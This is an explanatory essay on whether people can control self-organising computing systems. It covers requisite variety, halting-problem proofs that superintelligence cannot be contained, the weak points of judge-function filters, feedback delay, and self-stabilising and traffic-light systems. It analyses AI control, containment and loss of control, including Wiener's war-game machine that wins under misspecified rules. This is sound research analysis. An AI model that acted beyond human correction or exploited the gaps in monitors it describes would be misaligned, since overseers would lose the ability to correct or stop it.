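# Whether humans can control the development of self-organising computing systems

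## What control, design intent and self-organisation mean

A self-organising computing system is a program, or a group of programs, whose structure forms through some process instead of being written line by line by a programmer. The best-known examples are the neural networks behind today's language models. Engineers write a training procedure, choose the data and pick a number for the procedure to maximise or minimise. The procedure then adjusts the network's internal values, of which a large model has billions, and no engineer chooses any of them individually. Programs can also be evolved. A programmer writes a rule for producing variants and a test for ranking them, and the software generates new variants from those that score best. In both cases the finished system has properties that nobody wrote, which raises the question of whether people can control how such systems develop or can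 only start the process and observe the result.

The answer depends heavily on what control means, and defining control requires a few other terms. The designer is whoever sets the rules, the data or the conditions under which a system develops, and may be a person, a team or a company. Design intent is what the designer wanted the system to do. The objective is the measurable quantity that training or search raises or lowers. It only stands in for the intent, but the two are easily confused. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an early example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner presumably intends to make money, but the objective is the number of bottles produced. The factory makes an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six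 months earlier.

### Self-organisation and emergence

The scientific use of the word "self-organising" goes back to the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Many people at the time denied that a machine could be determinate and still undergo spontaneous changes in its own organisation. Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, pointed to the nervous system, where he saw much evidence for both properties. Turing (1950) similarly asked how a learning machine's rules can change if fixed rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that only lesser rules change, ones valid for a while, and that the rules governing the learning stay the same. A neural network fits this well, since its training procedure stays the same while its internal values change.

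It is harder to say what the word excludes. In *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (2005), the computer scientists De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation as an adaptive process in which a system acquires and maintains a structure by itself, without outside control. The system may take in data from outside, but not instructions. By this definition, a computer is self-organising if it configures the driver for a newly plugged-in device itself, but not if the user has to install the driver. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends largely on where one draws its boundary. Ashby later argued, in a 1962 paper, that there is really no such thing as self-organisation, according to the notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* reports that another cybernetician, Heinz von Foerster, had argued two years earlier that an organism never organises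 itself alone, but only together with its environment.

Whether a trained network is self-organising depends on what we count as part of the system. If the system is only the network, an outside procedure is plainly arranging it. But if we include the training procedure, order forms inside the system with only data coming in, and the designer sets the conditions without putting any part in place. This second case is self-organisation in the sense that matters for control, which is order that forms through interactions among a system's parts, without an outside agent arranging them.

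Emergence is different from self-organisation, though many authors use the two words as synonyms. De Wolf and Holvoet define emergence as a coherent pattern in the whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and that no part represents. A traffic jam is emergent, and it persists while individual cars leave and others join. Each property can occur without the other. The volume of a gas emerges from attraction and repulsion between its particles, but the gas is not organising itself, because it is in a stationary state and its structure does not increase. A group of software agents (programs that act on their own) can organise itself without outside help when every agent holds a model of the behaviour the whole group should reach, but that behaviour is not emergent, because each agent already represents it.

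With the group of agents, a designer can open any member and read the plan. In the emergent case there is no plan to read, and De Wolf and Holvoet conclude that people can control the actions of the parts but cannot directly control the whole. They base this on their definition, not on an experiment. A designer may still be able to steer the whole indirectly, by altering the parts or their surroundings and watching what happens.

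Writers on emergence also conflate the claim that a system's behaviour is hard to predict from its parts with the much stronger claim that it could not be predicted, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. De Wolf and Holvoet collect formulations of both claims and themselves call emergent properties irreducible to the parts, but they caution that the collective behaviour is still implicit in the parts if one studies them within the whole system rather than in isolation. The stronger claim is hard to justify for computing systems, since anyone with the program, its inputs and enough time can run it and observe the behaviour.

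The question of control depends only on the weaker claim, because a designer who cannot work out what a system will do before it does it gains little from knowing that a longer calculation would have shown it. Even a small program that is neither irreducible nor self-organising can be hard to predict. Turing set up one on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

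### What it takes to be in control

Most discussion of AI and "loss of control" does not define control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. The paper defines being in control as being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Faster-than-light travel is excluded because it is unattainable, and winning the lottery is excluded because a person who wins does so by luck, not reliably. The paper leaves the required level of reliability to the context. An engineer may require equipment to work 95 per cent of the time, but an artist cannot use a percentage to judge whether a picture is good.

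Control in this sense can apply to a particular goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it and returns yes or no. A person is in control of *g* if the function returns yes for at least one system available to them. So a person can be in control of one goal and not another, even if one is a sub-goal of the other. For example, a company might be able to reliably get a model that writes grammatical English but not one that never misleads its users.

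This definition has a weakness when applied to designers. It lets them choose the goal, so they can stay in control by asking for less. A laboratory whose only goal for a training run is a better score on some test may be entirely in control by this standard, even if the system also behaves in ways the laboratory did not want. The definition is useful only if the goal is the full design intent, including what the designer wanted the system not to do. It should also allow for correction, because a designer who reaches the goal by correcting the system along the way is as much in control as one who reaches it at the first attempt. Loss of control is then a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, and it varies in severity and duration.

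According to Chin and colleagues, being in control has four requirements, and an office thermostat illustrates most of them:

1. **Goal-setting.** Somebody must be able to set goals, and to re-set them when they prove unattainable or stop being worth having. The thermostat cannot do this; the person who chooses 20°C does it.
2. **A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.** The thermometer reads the room, the controller compares the reading with the target, the heater acts, and the next reading takes in the heater's effect.
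3. **Enough variety of response** to match what the environment throws up, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails, and so does a strong one that checks the temperature once a year.
4. **Aligned sub-goals.** Where a system contains parts with goals of their own, pursuing those goals must help to achieve the main one.

The thermostat is too simple an example for alignment, so Chin and colleagues use a delivery company. The company sets routes and schedules and may offer a bonus for meeting a target, but it does not steer the trucks. It depends on drivers whose own aims lead them to deliver the parcels. The drivers' dislikes and hobbies are irrelevant as long as they do not affect the work.

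Variety and alignment tend to conflict. Strict rules limit what a driver can do when a road closes, while more discretion gives the driver more ways to depart from what the company wants. Wiener had made a similar point about slavery, which he thought was cruel and also self-contradictory, because the owner wants the slave to be both intelligent and subservient and cannot have both completely. The conflict is hard to avoid with self-organising systems, because designers use them for their latitude. A designer trains a network or breeds a program to get a solution that the designer could not write down.

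On this account, nobody has absolute control, because goals can fail, loops can break down, and no stock of responses covers every disturbance. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep at every moment. Some social theorists would say that even this claims too much. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that an outsider can only perturb a self-reproducing system, not command it, and they call control a collapsing fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that these critics recommend alternatives, such as observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions, that come very close to control as they themselves define it. The reply seems right, and it also removes an apparent contradiction in the idea of controlling something that organises itself. A system can be self-organising even if an outside agent sets the conditions and reliably gets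 the intended result, as long as that agent does not arrange the parts. Whether designers do get the intended result is an empirical question.

### Process and product, foresight and correction

A designer may control the process by which a system develops without controlling the system that results. Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, or some other criterion, and he thought there were probably a great many satisfactory solutions. A teacher who picks the criterion, runs the search and can halt it at will controls the process, but the criterion does not determine which of the satisfactory behaviours the search finds. People can also control a system without having controlled its development. The truck driver in the delivery company had no part in designing the brakes but can check them, use them and report them when they fail, which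 is enough control for most purposes. A firm that deploys a model trained by someone else is in a similar position, though its means of control are less familiar.

People can control the product by predicting how it will behave or by correcting it later. Turing wrote that in ordinary computation the user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside. He added that the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Such predictions would presumably rest on its past behaviour rather than on inspection.

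A decade later Wiener had an actual example in checkers programs that learned from past games, re-weighting the features of a position according to which games they had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the programs could beat the people who programmed them, and their tactics were sometimes quite unforeseen. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have completely effective control over them. By Chin and colleagues' definition this goes too far, because a programmer who wanted a strong player got one. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves, but that is harmless in checkers.

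It is less harmless where mistakes are serious, because the designer then has to rely on correction, which takes time. Wiener granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. The operator of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch but learn too late when to use it, because the sensing part of the control loop has failed.

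Wiener therefore warned that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in before it finishes, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one that people really desire. His worst case was a machine that learns to conduct a push-button war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules at the cost of national survival.

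However, the warning is conditional, because foresight and correction can partly substitute for each other. A designer who has time to notice mistakes and the means to undo them can begin with an imperfect statement of purpose. Turing also linked the unreliability of learned behaviour to the possibility of revising it, writing that if learned processes gave complete certainty of result, they could not be unlearned.

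How far designers can control a system, or make it match their intent, depends on how the system comes about. In optimisation, a training procedure adjusts a system in many steps to raise or lower an objective. In selection, some variants leave more descendants than others, and either people or the environment determines which. In copying, a program makes further instances of itself, so a single fault can be repeated in many copies. In interaction, separate programs respond to one another, and the group may behave in ways that nobody could discover by examining each program alone. In successor-building, one system designs, trains or modifies a later one, so the designer's intent shapes the result indirectly, through a machine.

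## What a controller needs and what no one can verify in advance

Some limits on control apply to any system, however it came about. A controller may have too few responses to deal with what happens, and no general method can answer certain questions about a program before it runs.

### Requisite variety

Ashby gave the requirement for variety a precise form in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A disturbance is anything that could push a system off course. When one occurs, a regulator picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. If different disturbances always give different outcomes under the same response, a regulator that has R possible responses and faces D possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

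With 8 disturbances and 2 responses, the minimum is 4. Here is a case in which a regulator can reach it, with letters standing for outcomes:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Response B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

A regulator that uses response A for disturbances 1 to 4 and response B for 5 to 8 limits the outcomes to a, b, c and d. It cannot do better even if it always knows which disturbance has occurred, because it must use the same response for at least four disturbances, which lead to four different outcomes. With a less convenient table, it would do worse. The limit can also be calculated in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, so subtracting the responses from the disturbances leaves 2 bits, or four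 outcomes.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites the law as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It quotes a passage in which Ashby applied the law to human intelligence, which he took to be the power to select right answers from wrong ones. A person's power of selection cannot exceed the amount of information they can take in and pass on. This limit makes it difficult to supervise a system that meets more situations than the supervisor can tell apart.

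However, the law does not fix D or R. Engineers can add responses with tools, such as monitoring software that reacts automatically, and reduce disturbances by constraining the system. A program that can read only one folder has fewer ways to go wrong than one with access to a whole network. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, and four outcomes may all be acceptable.

The D/R limit also depends on the condition that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. If cutting the power stops a program whatever it was doing, that one response gives all eight disturbances the same outcome, and the limit does not apply. A switch like this lets people control whether the program runs, but not how well it does its job. Ashby saw value in the law, comparing it to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things like perpetual motion but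 later proved very useful to engineers.

### Why no general safety checker exists

Having enough responses helps only if the controller knows which one to use. Computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve, rules out a program that can correctly predict, for every other program, whether running it will do harm.

The basic result is Turing's proof in the 1930s that no checker can always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

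In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which is easy to determine.

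Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D and returns whether running them will harm humans. Their proof that there is no such function goes as follows:

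1. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and afterwards runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T halts. It therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I.
4. A Harm function that worked for every program would work for HaltHarm, and its answer would reveal whether T halts.
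5. Since this works for any T and I, the Harm function would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

These steps don't depend on intelligence, and they apply equally to a program that checks phone apps for harm. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, arguing that the machine and the state of the world it takes as input are arbitrarily complex. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

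### What the proof leaves possible

The proof shows that no single checker can be right about every program, but people usually want to know about one particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also rejects the added assumption, because engineers could in principle build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It grants that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice.

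Another way around the theorem is to accept only one kind of mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment strategy to let every harmless program run. A checker could instead approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and block everything else. It would block some harmless programs, perhaps most of them, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as the proofs were sound and concerned the right property. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. With a cautious checker, all the errors could be harmless programs that it blocked.

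The disagreement is then about how many useful programs such a checker could approve. Alfonseca and colleagues expect formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to be useless for superintelligence. It works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under those restrictions. This is their best argument, but it is an engineering judgement, not a theorem. CSER points to successes such as proving that an operating system is correctly implemented. However, the most autonomous AI agents write and run their own code, as Melo and colleagues note, and this makes them more like the machine Alfonseca and colleagues assumed.

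Research on the busy beaver problem gives some idea of how much can be proved about programs that nobody designed. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with two symbols and *n* internal states takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(*n*) could tell whether an *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, so no program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to illustrate how hard containment would be. At the time, S(5) was unknown because about 40 five-state machines were unresolved.

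*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since proved that S(5) is 47,176,870 by listing 181,385,789 machines and deciding whether each one halts. No universal method exists, so the paper uses a series of partial methods, most of which resemble the cautious checker. Those methods replace the configurations a machine visits with a larger, simpler set, then show that the machine can never leave this set and that the set contains no halting configuration. None of the partial methods worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, far too many to simulate one by one. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, checked the entire result.

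Proofs become much harder to find for only slightly larger machines. Whether some six-state machines halt is an open question, and Blanchard and colleagues believe it is mathematically hard. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot settle the behaviour of a certain 748-state machine. CSER writes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. That may be true of programs that people write, but nobody designed the hard six-state machines to be hard. They exist among the possible machines, and training and evolution also search through possible programs.

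Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify finished systems. The designer starts with a finite set of components that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it, so anything built from these has the property too. Related ideas appear in self-stabilising systems, which provably return to correct operation from any state, and in proposals for programs that modify themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement.

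Halting is one property that designers can build in. A feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops. In principle one could test it on every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. An input of *L* bits has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible values, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for a black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter as a more practical alternative. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a standard approved one. Every output the system returns then passes the judge function's check, whatever the network has learned.

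The judge is the weak point, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty. When an output has consequences in the outside world, recognising harm may be about as hard as the original problem. Loops also undermine the guarantee. A language model may stop after every reply and still be part of an agent that calls it repeatedly with no fixed end, and a judge that approves each reply separately has not approved the sequence. Limiting the agent's total number of steps makes it halt, so its alignment becomes decidable, but Melo and colleagues stress that this does not make it aligned.

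Real computers have finite memory, so questions about them are decidable despite all of these impossibility proofs, but that does not make the checking practical. Melo and colleagues argue that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger than the one it checks, and that checking the larger computer would take a larger one still.

### The case that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy makes a broader claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he argues that it has no complete solution. He grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, but his argument concerns what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

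He distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts the passenger would benefit from a workout.

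Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether or not it obeys. He thinks delegated control is not control, because the machine decides everything and its values would differ from ours. He sees implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes, and says they guarantee neither safety nor control.

The paradox proves little, because if control means reliably achieving attainable goals, failing to carry out a contradictory order is not a loss of control. No agent can carry out every possible order, since some orders contradict themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) accept in *Impossibility Results in AI* that this result holds for any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including humans, yet employers still direct their staff. The argument about implicit and aligned control matters more, since many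 practical proposals aim at something of that kind, but Yampolskiy mostly asserts rather than derives the trade-off between safety and control.

Yampolskiy also requires complete certainty that AI is safe, because he thinks anything less is inadequate when the survival of humanity is at stake. But no technology can meet that standard, as his own earlier work implies. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that whatever verifies a program would itself need verifying, and so on without end, so more computation can raise confidence but never make it complete. The same regress applies to aircraft software, so it gives no special reason to think that AI is uncontrollable. It does mean that the question of whether humans can control AI has to include what level of risk is acceptable.

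Yampolskiy has a stronger case about the burden of proof than about impossibility. In 2020 he found no proof or rigorous argument that people can control a superintelligence even in principle, and he complained that safety research assumed they could. The objections to his impossibility argument do not show that control is possible.

### Computational irreducibility

Even when a program can answer a question about a system's future, working out the answer may take as long as waiting for the event. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its later states is to go through the steps.

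His best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all update their colours together according to a fixed rule. Each cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, but reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the pattern grows from 1 to 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no regularity that anyone has found. Nobody knows a way to learn its colour after a million steps that takes much less work than running the rule that many times. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists either, so the irreducibility of Rule 30 is a plausible conjecture.

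Irreducibility is different from undecidability. The halting problem is to determine whether a program will ever stop, with no time limit, and for some programs there may be no way to find out. In Rule 30, anyone can compute the colour of any cell at any given step, but not much faster than the automaton does.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove, from theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and irreducible behaviour. It assumes that general intelligence requires this much expressiveness. Even if it does, a system that can behave irreducibly need not do so in the tasks people give it. For example, the payroll program on an office computer is predictable even though the same computer can run Rule 30.

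People can also make firm predictions about irreducible processes without predicting the details. The pattern in Rule 30 spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction, so people can know without running the automaton that a cell 1,000 places from the start stays white for the first 999 steps. Similarly, a designer can limit which files a program may change without knowing what it will compute.

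Another option is to test a system by running a copy first. This works perfectly for Rule 30, because the automaton has no inputs. But an AI system responds to outside data, and testers can observe only how it responds to the data they thought to supply.

### Feedback and delay

A thermostat needs no long-range predictions. It does not have to forecast the weather or who will open a window, because it measures the temperature and heats the room whatever the cause of the cold, as long as the heater can overcome it. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby to argue that a good decision-maker must have a model of the environment it manipulates. A thermostat's model can be as simple as the fact that heating makes the room warmer. Similarly, a designer can correct a self-organising system by watching its behaviour, without understanding everything inside it, as long as the designer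 knows in which direction each correction will change that behaviour.

In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby points out that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect. It gets information about disturbances only through the errors they cause, so the better it works, the less information it gets. An error of half a degree doesn't matter in a heated room, but if even one error would be intolerable, the designer has to block the disturbance before it causes one.

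Delay can make correction fail even when small errors are tolerable. Suppose a room has been 4 degrees too cold for some time. Every minute, a controller adds or removes exactly enough heat to cancel the error in its latest reading. These are the errors in degrees, with negative numbers for too cold:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
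| Reading 1 minute old | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reading 2 minutes old | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | −4 | −12 | −16 |

With a current reading, the controller brings the room to the target temperature in a minute. When the reading is a minute old, the controller keeps heating after the room has reached the target, because it is still responding to the earlier cold, and the temperature swings back and forth forever. With a two-minute delay, the swings grow, and the temperature ends up much further from the target than it was at the start. The target, the accuracy of the sensor and the strength of the heater are the same in all three cases.

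One remedy is to correct more gently. If the controller cancels only a quarter of the error each time, the room settles at the target with either delay, but more slowly. Another remedy is to estimate the current temperature from the delayed reading by adding the effect of the heat supplied since then. This requires predicting only as far ahead as the delay, which is much easier than foreseeing everything the system will ever do.

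Neither remedy is enough for the machines Wiener warned about, which act too fast for anyone to step in and whose actions can't be undone. Chin and colleagues include late indicators, badly timed actions and too little time to react among the ways of losing control. A company that reviews an AI system's behaviour once a month can correct a gradual decline in the quality of its answers, but not a fault that does all its damage in an afternoon. To deal with such a fault, the company would have to check more often, slow the system down or restrict in advance what it can do.

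## Systems engineered to organise themselves

Some systems correct their own errors without a supervisor. The most favourable cases for designers are the few systems for which people have proved in advance that the correction always works.

### Dijkstra's token ring

Computers that share a printer have to take turns. This is easy if they can all read a common record of whose turn it is, but harder if each one can read only its neighbours' states. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) pointed out that the designs he knew for the harder case could stay in a wrong state forever once something put them there, and usually did. He called a system self-stabilising if it always reaches an acceptable state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order its parts move in. As far as he knew, it had been an open question for more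 than a year whether any non-trivial system could do this.

His simplest solution has N + 1 machines in a ring, numbered from 0 to N. Each machine holds a value from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N, and can read the value of the machine on its left. The machine to the left of machine 0 is the last one, machine N. There are two rules:

- Machine 0 may move when its value equals the last machine's. It then adds 1, returning to 0 after K − 1.
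- Every other machine may move when its value differs from its left neighbour's. It then copies that value.

Being allowed to move is the token, and the machine that has it may use the printer. The system is therefore working correctly when exactly one machine may move. Suppose there are three machines, K is 4, and a fault has left the values at 2, 0 and 3:

| State | Machines that may move | What happens next |
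|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 3) | 1 and 2 | Machine 1 copies the 2 |
| (2, 2, 3) | 2 | Machine 2 copies the 2 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | Machine 0 adds 1 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 1 | Machine 1 copies the 3 |
| (3, 3, 2) | 2 | Machine 2 copies the 3 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 0 | Machine 0 adds 1 |

One move removes the error, and the token then goes round the ring indefinitely. If machine 2 had moved first, the state would have been (2, 0, 0), in which only machine 1 may move. Neither rule refers to errors, and no machine has information about how many others may move.

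Dijkstra left the proof out of his paper. The following version uses the reasoning in Hoepman (1999), in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N*:

1. Some machine can always move. If machines 1 to N all match their left neighbours, every value in the ring is the same, so machine 0 can move.
2. Machine 0 keeps moving. While it stands still, the others can only copy existing values along the ring, and they soon run out of copying to do.
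3. Since K is greater than N, machines 1 to N cannot hold all the possible values between them. New values enter the ring only at machine 0, which counts through all K of them and so eventually holds one that no other machine has.
4. Machine 0 cannot move again until the last machine has that value too, which requires every machine in between to have copied it. All the values are then equal, and from then on exactly one machine may move at a time.

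Even with rules this short, it is easy to get the exact conditions wrong. Dijkstra thanked a colleague for showing that an earlier attempt was fallacious, and he later wrote that counterexamples ruled out smaller values of K. Hoepman looked for a counterexample with K equal to N, found none, and proved that the ring still stabilises if N is greater than 1. Mistakes like these are a good reason to check proofs by machine, and *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization* (Altisen, Corbineau and Devismes, 2016) presents software for doing so.

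The guarantee depends on several assumptions. A scheduler, which Dijkstra called the central daemon, selects one machine at a time, and that machine reads its neighbour's value correctly. Machine 0 must follow a different rule from the others, and Dijkstra said the crucial discovery was that the machines could not all be identical. Faults may change the values but not the rules, and they must stop long enough for the ring to recover.

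The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens before the ring recovers. In the state (2, 0, 3), two machines may use the printer at once. This might spoil a page, but the machines that worried Wiener act quickly and irreversibly, so they could do harm before the system stabilised.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions for other algorithms. *Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof that computers running the algorithm will arrange themselves into a tree of shortest routes, even if an unfair scheduler keeps passing over one that is ready to move. The number of steps can, however, grow exponentially. Software can also find some of these rules. Given only a specification of what a three-machine ring should do, the tool in *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Self-Stabilizing Protocols* (2015) produced a solution identical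 to Dijkstra's.

### Managing a system from above

In the token ring, the parts do all the correcting. Another approach is to add a layer of software that watches a system and adjusts it. IBM began promoting this idea in 2001 under the name autonomic computing, because computer networks were becoming too complex for administrators to manage by hand. The administrator sets a policy, and the software carries it out in a loop of four steps. For a website that must answer within a second, the loop might work as follows:

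1. **Monitor.** The software measures how long the site takes to answer.
2. **Analyse.** It compares the times with the policy and finds that the servers are overloaded.
3. **Plan.** It works out that two more servers would be enough.
4. **Execute.** It starts them, and the next measurement reflects the change.

IBM's control loop works like a thermostat's, but with an explicit planning step. IBM expected a large system to contain hundreds or even thousands of these loops, which might interfere with one another.

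Organic computing, a mainly German research programme, applies a similar loop to systems that already organise themselves. *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (2018) describes the standard architecture, in which an observer and a controller form a layer above the working system. The observer turns measurements into a description of the current situation, and the controller uses this description to change the system's behaviour. The controller can learn which strategy works best, but it has to choose from rules it has been given. According to *Emergent Control* (Dittrich and Kreyssig, 2011), if the upper layer fails, the working system can carry on but can no longer adapt.

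### Self-organising traffic lights

Traffic lights are a good test of these ideas because engineers can measure the results in seconds of waiting. Engineers usually coordinate the lights with a green wave, a fixed timetable that lets cars drive along a main road at a set speed without stopping. The timetable does not adjust to actual traffic.

In *Self-organizing Traffic Lights*, Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe replaced the timetable with a rule that each intersection follows separately. Every second, the controller adds the number of cars approaching its red light to a running count. When the count reaches a threshold, the lights switch, unless the current green has just begun or one or two cars on the road with the green light are within 25 metres of the crossing. A lone car therefore waits longer at a red light, which gives others time to join it, while a large group gets a green light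 quickly, sometimes before it arrives. The gaps between groups let cross traffic through. Green waves form where there is demand, although the intersections do not communicate.

Cools and colleagues simulated the Rue de la Loi, a busy one-way avenue in Brussels, using the city's hourly traffic counts. Depending on the time of day, cars waited 34 to 64 per cent as long as under the existing green wave, and half as long on average. Journey times were about 25 per cent shorter. These figures favour the method because they are for the best settings found, but it also outperformed the green wave over a wide range of other settings.

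In *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues describe a trial of a related system, SURTRAC, on real streets, at nine intersections in Pittsburgh. A computer at each intersection schedules the approaching traffic, as often as once a second, and sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of the cars heading their way. The researchers drove through the area at four times of day, before and after installation, and found overall improvements of 20 to 40 per cent in measures such as travel time, stops and emissions. The US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) reports improvements of more than 25 per cent in travel time, speed, stops and waiting across twelve routes. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes in traffic contributed, but the effect is large.

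In SURTRAC, neighbouring schedules could oscillate in response to each other, and queues could spill back and block the previous intersection. Good local schedules did not prevent these problems, so the designers added a mechanism for each.

*Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (Lämmer and Helbing, 2008) describes a more serious failure. A rule that is optimal for a single intersection keeps its queues short. When two such intersections feed traffic to each other, the queues can grow without limit, even with the same inflow. The lights stay green for long periods on streets whose queues have already cleared. A designer who tested each intersection separately would not have found this problem.

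Their remedy is to combine two rules. One minimises waiting time using short-term forecasts of arriving traffic. The other is a supervisor that takes over only when a queue exceeds a critical length, gives that street a green light until the queue clears or a time limit runs out, and then hands control back. The designer chooses how often, on average, each street should get a green light. For the queues to stay finite, this interval *T* must satisfy

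*T* ≥ (total switching time) / (1 − total load),

where each street's load is its arrival rate divided by the rate at which cars can leave on green. If two streets each need 5 seconds for switching and have a load of 40 per cent, *T* must be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50 seconds. At 45 per cent each, it must be at least 100 seconds. At 50 per cent each, no interval is long enough, because switching uses up time that the traffic needs.

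### Steering without arranging the parts

Researchers call this approach guided self-organisation. The designer steers a system towards certain outcomes, mainly through local rules, boundary conditions and invariants, without putting its parts in place.

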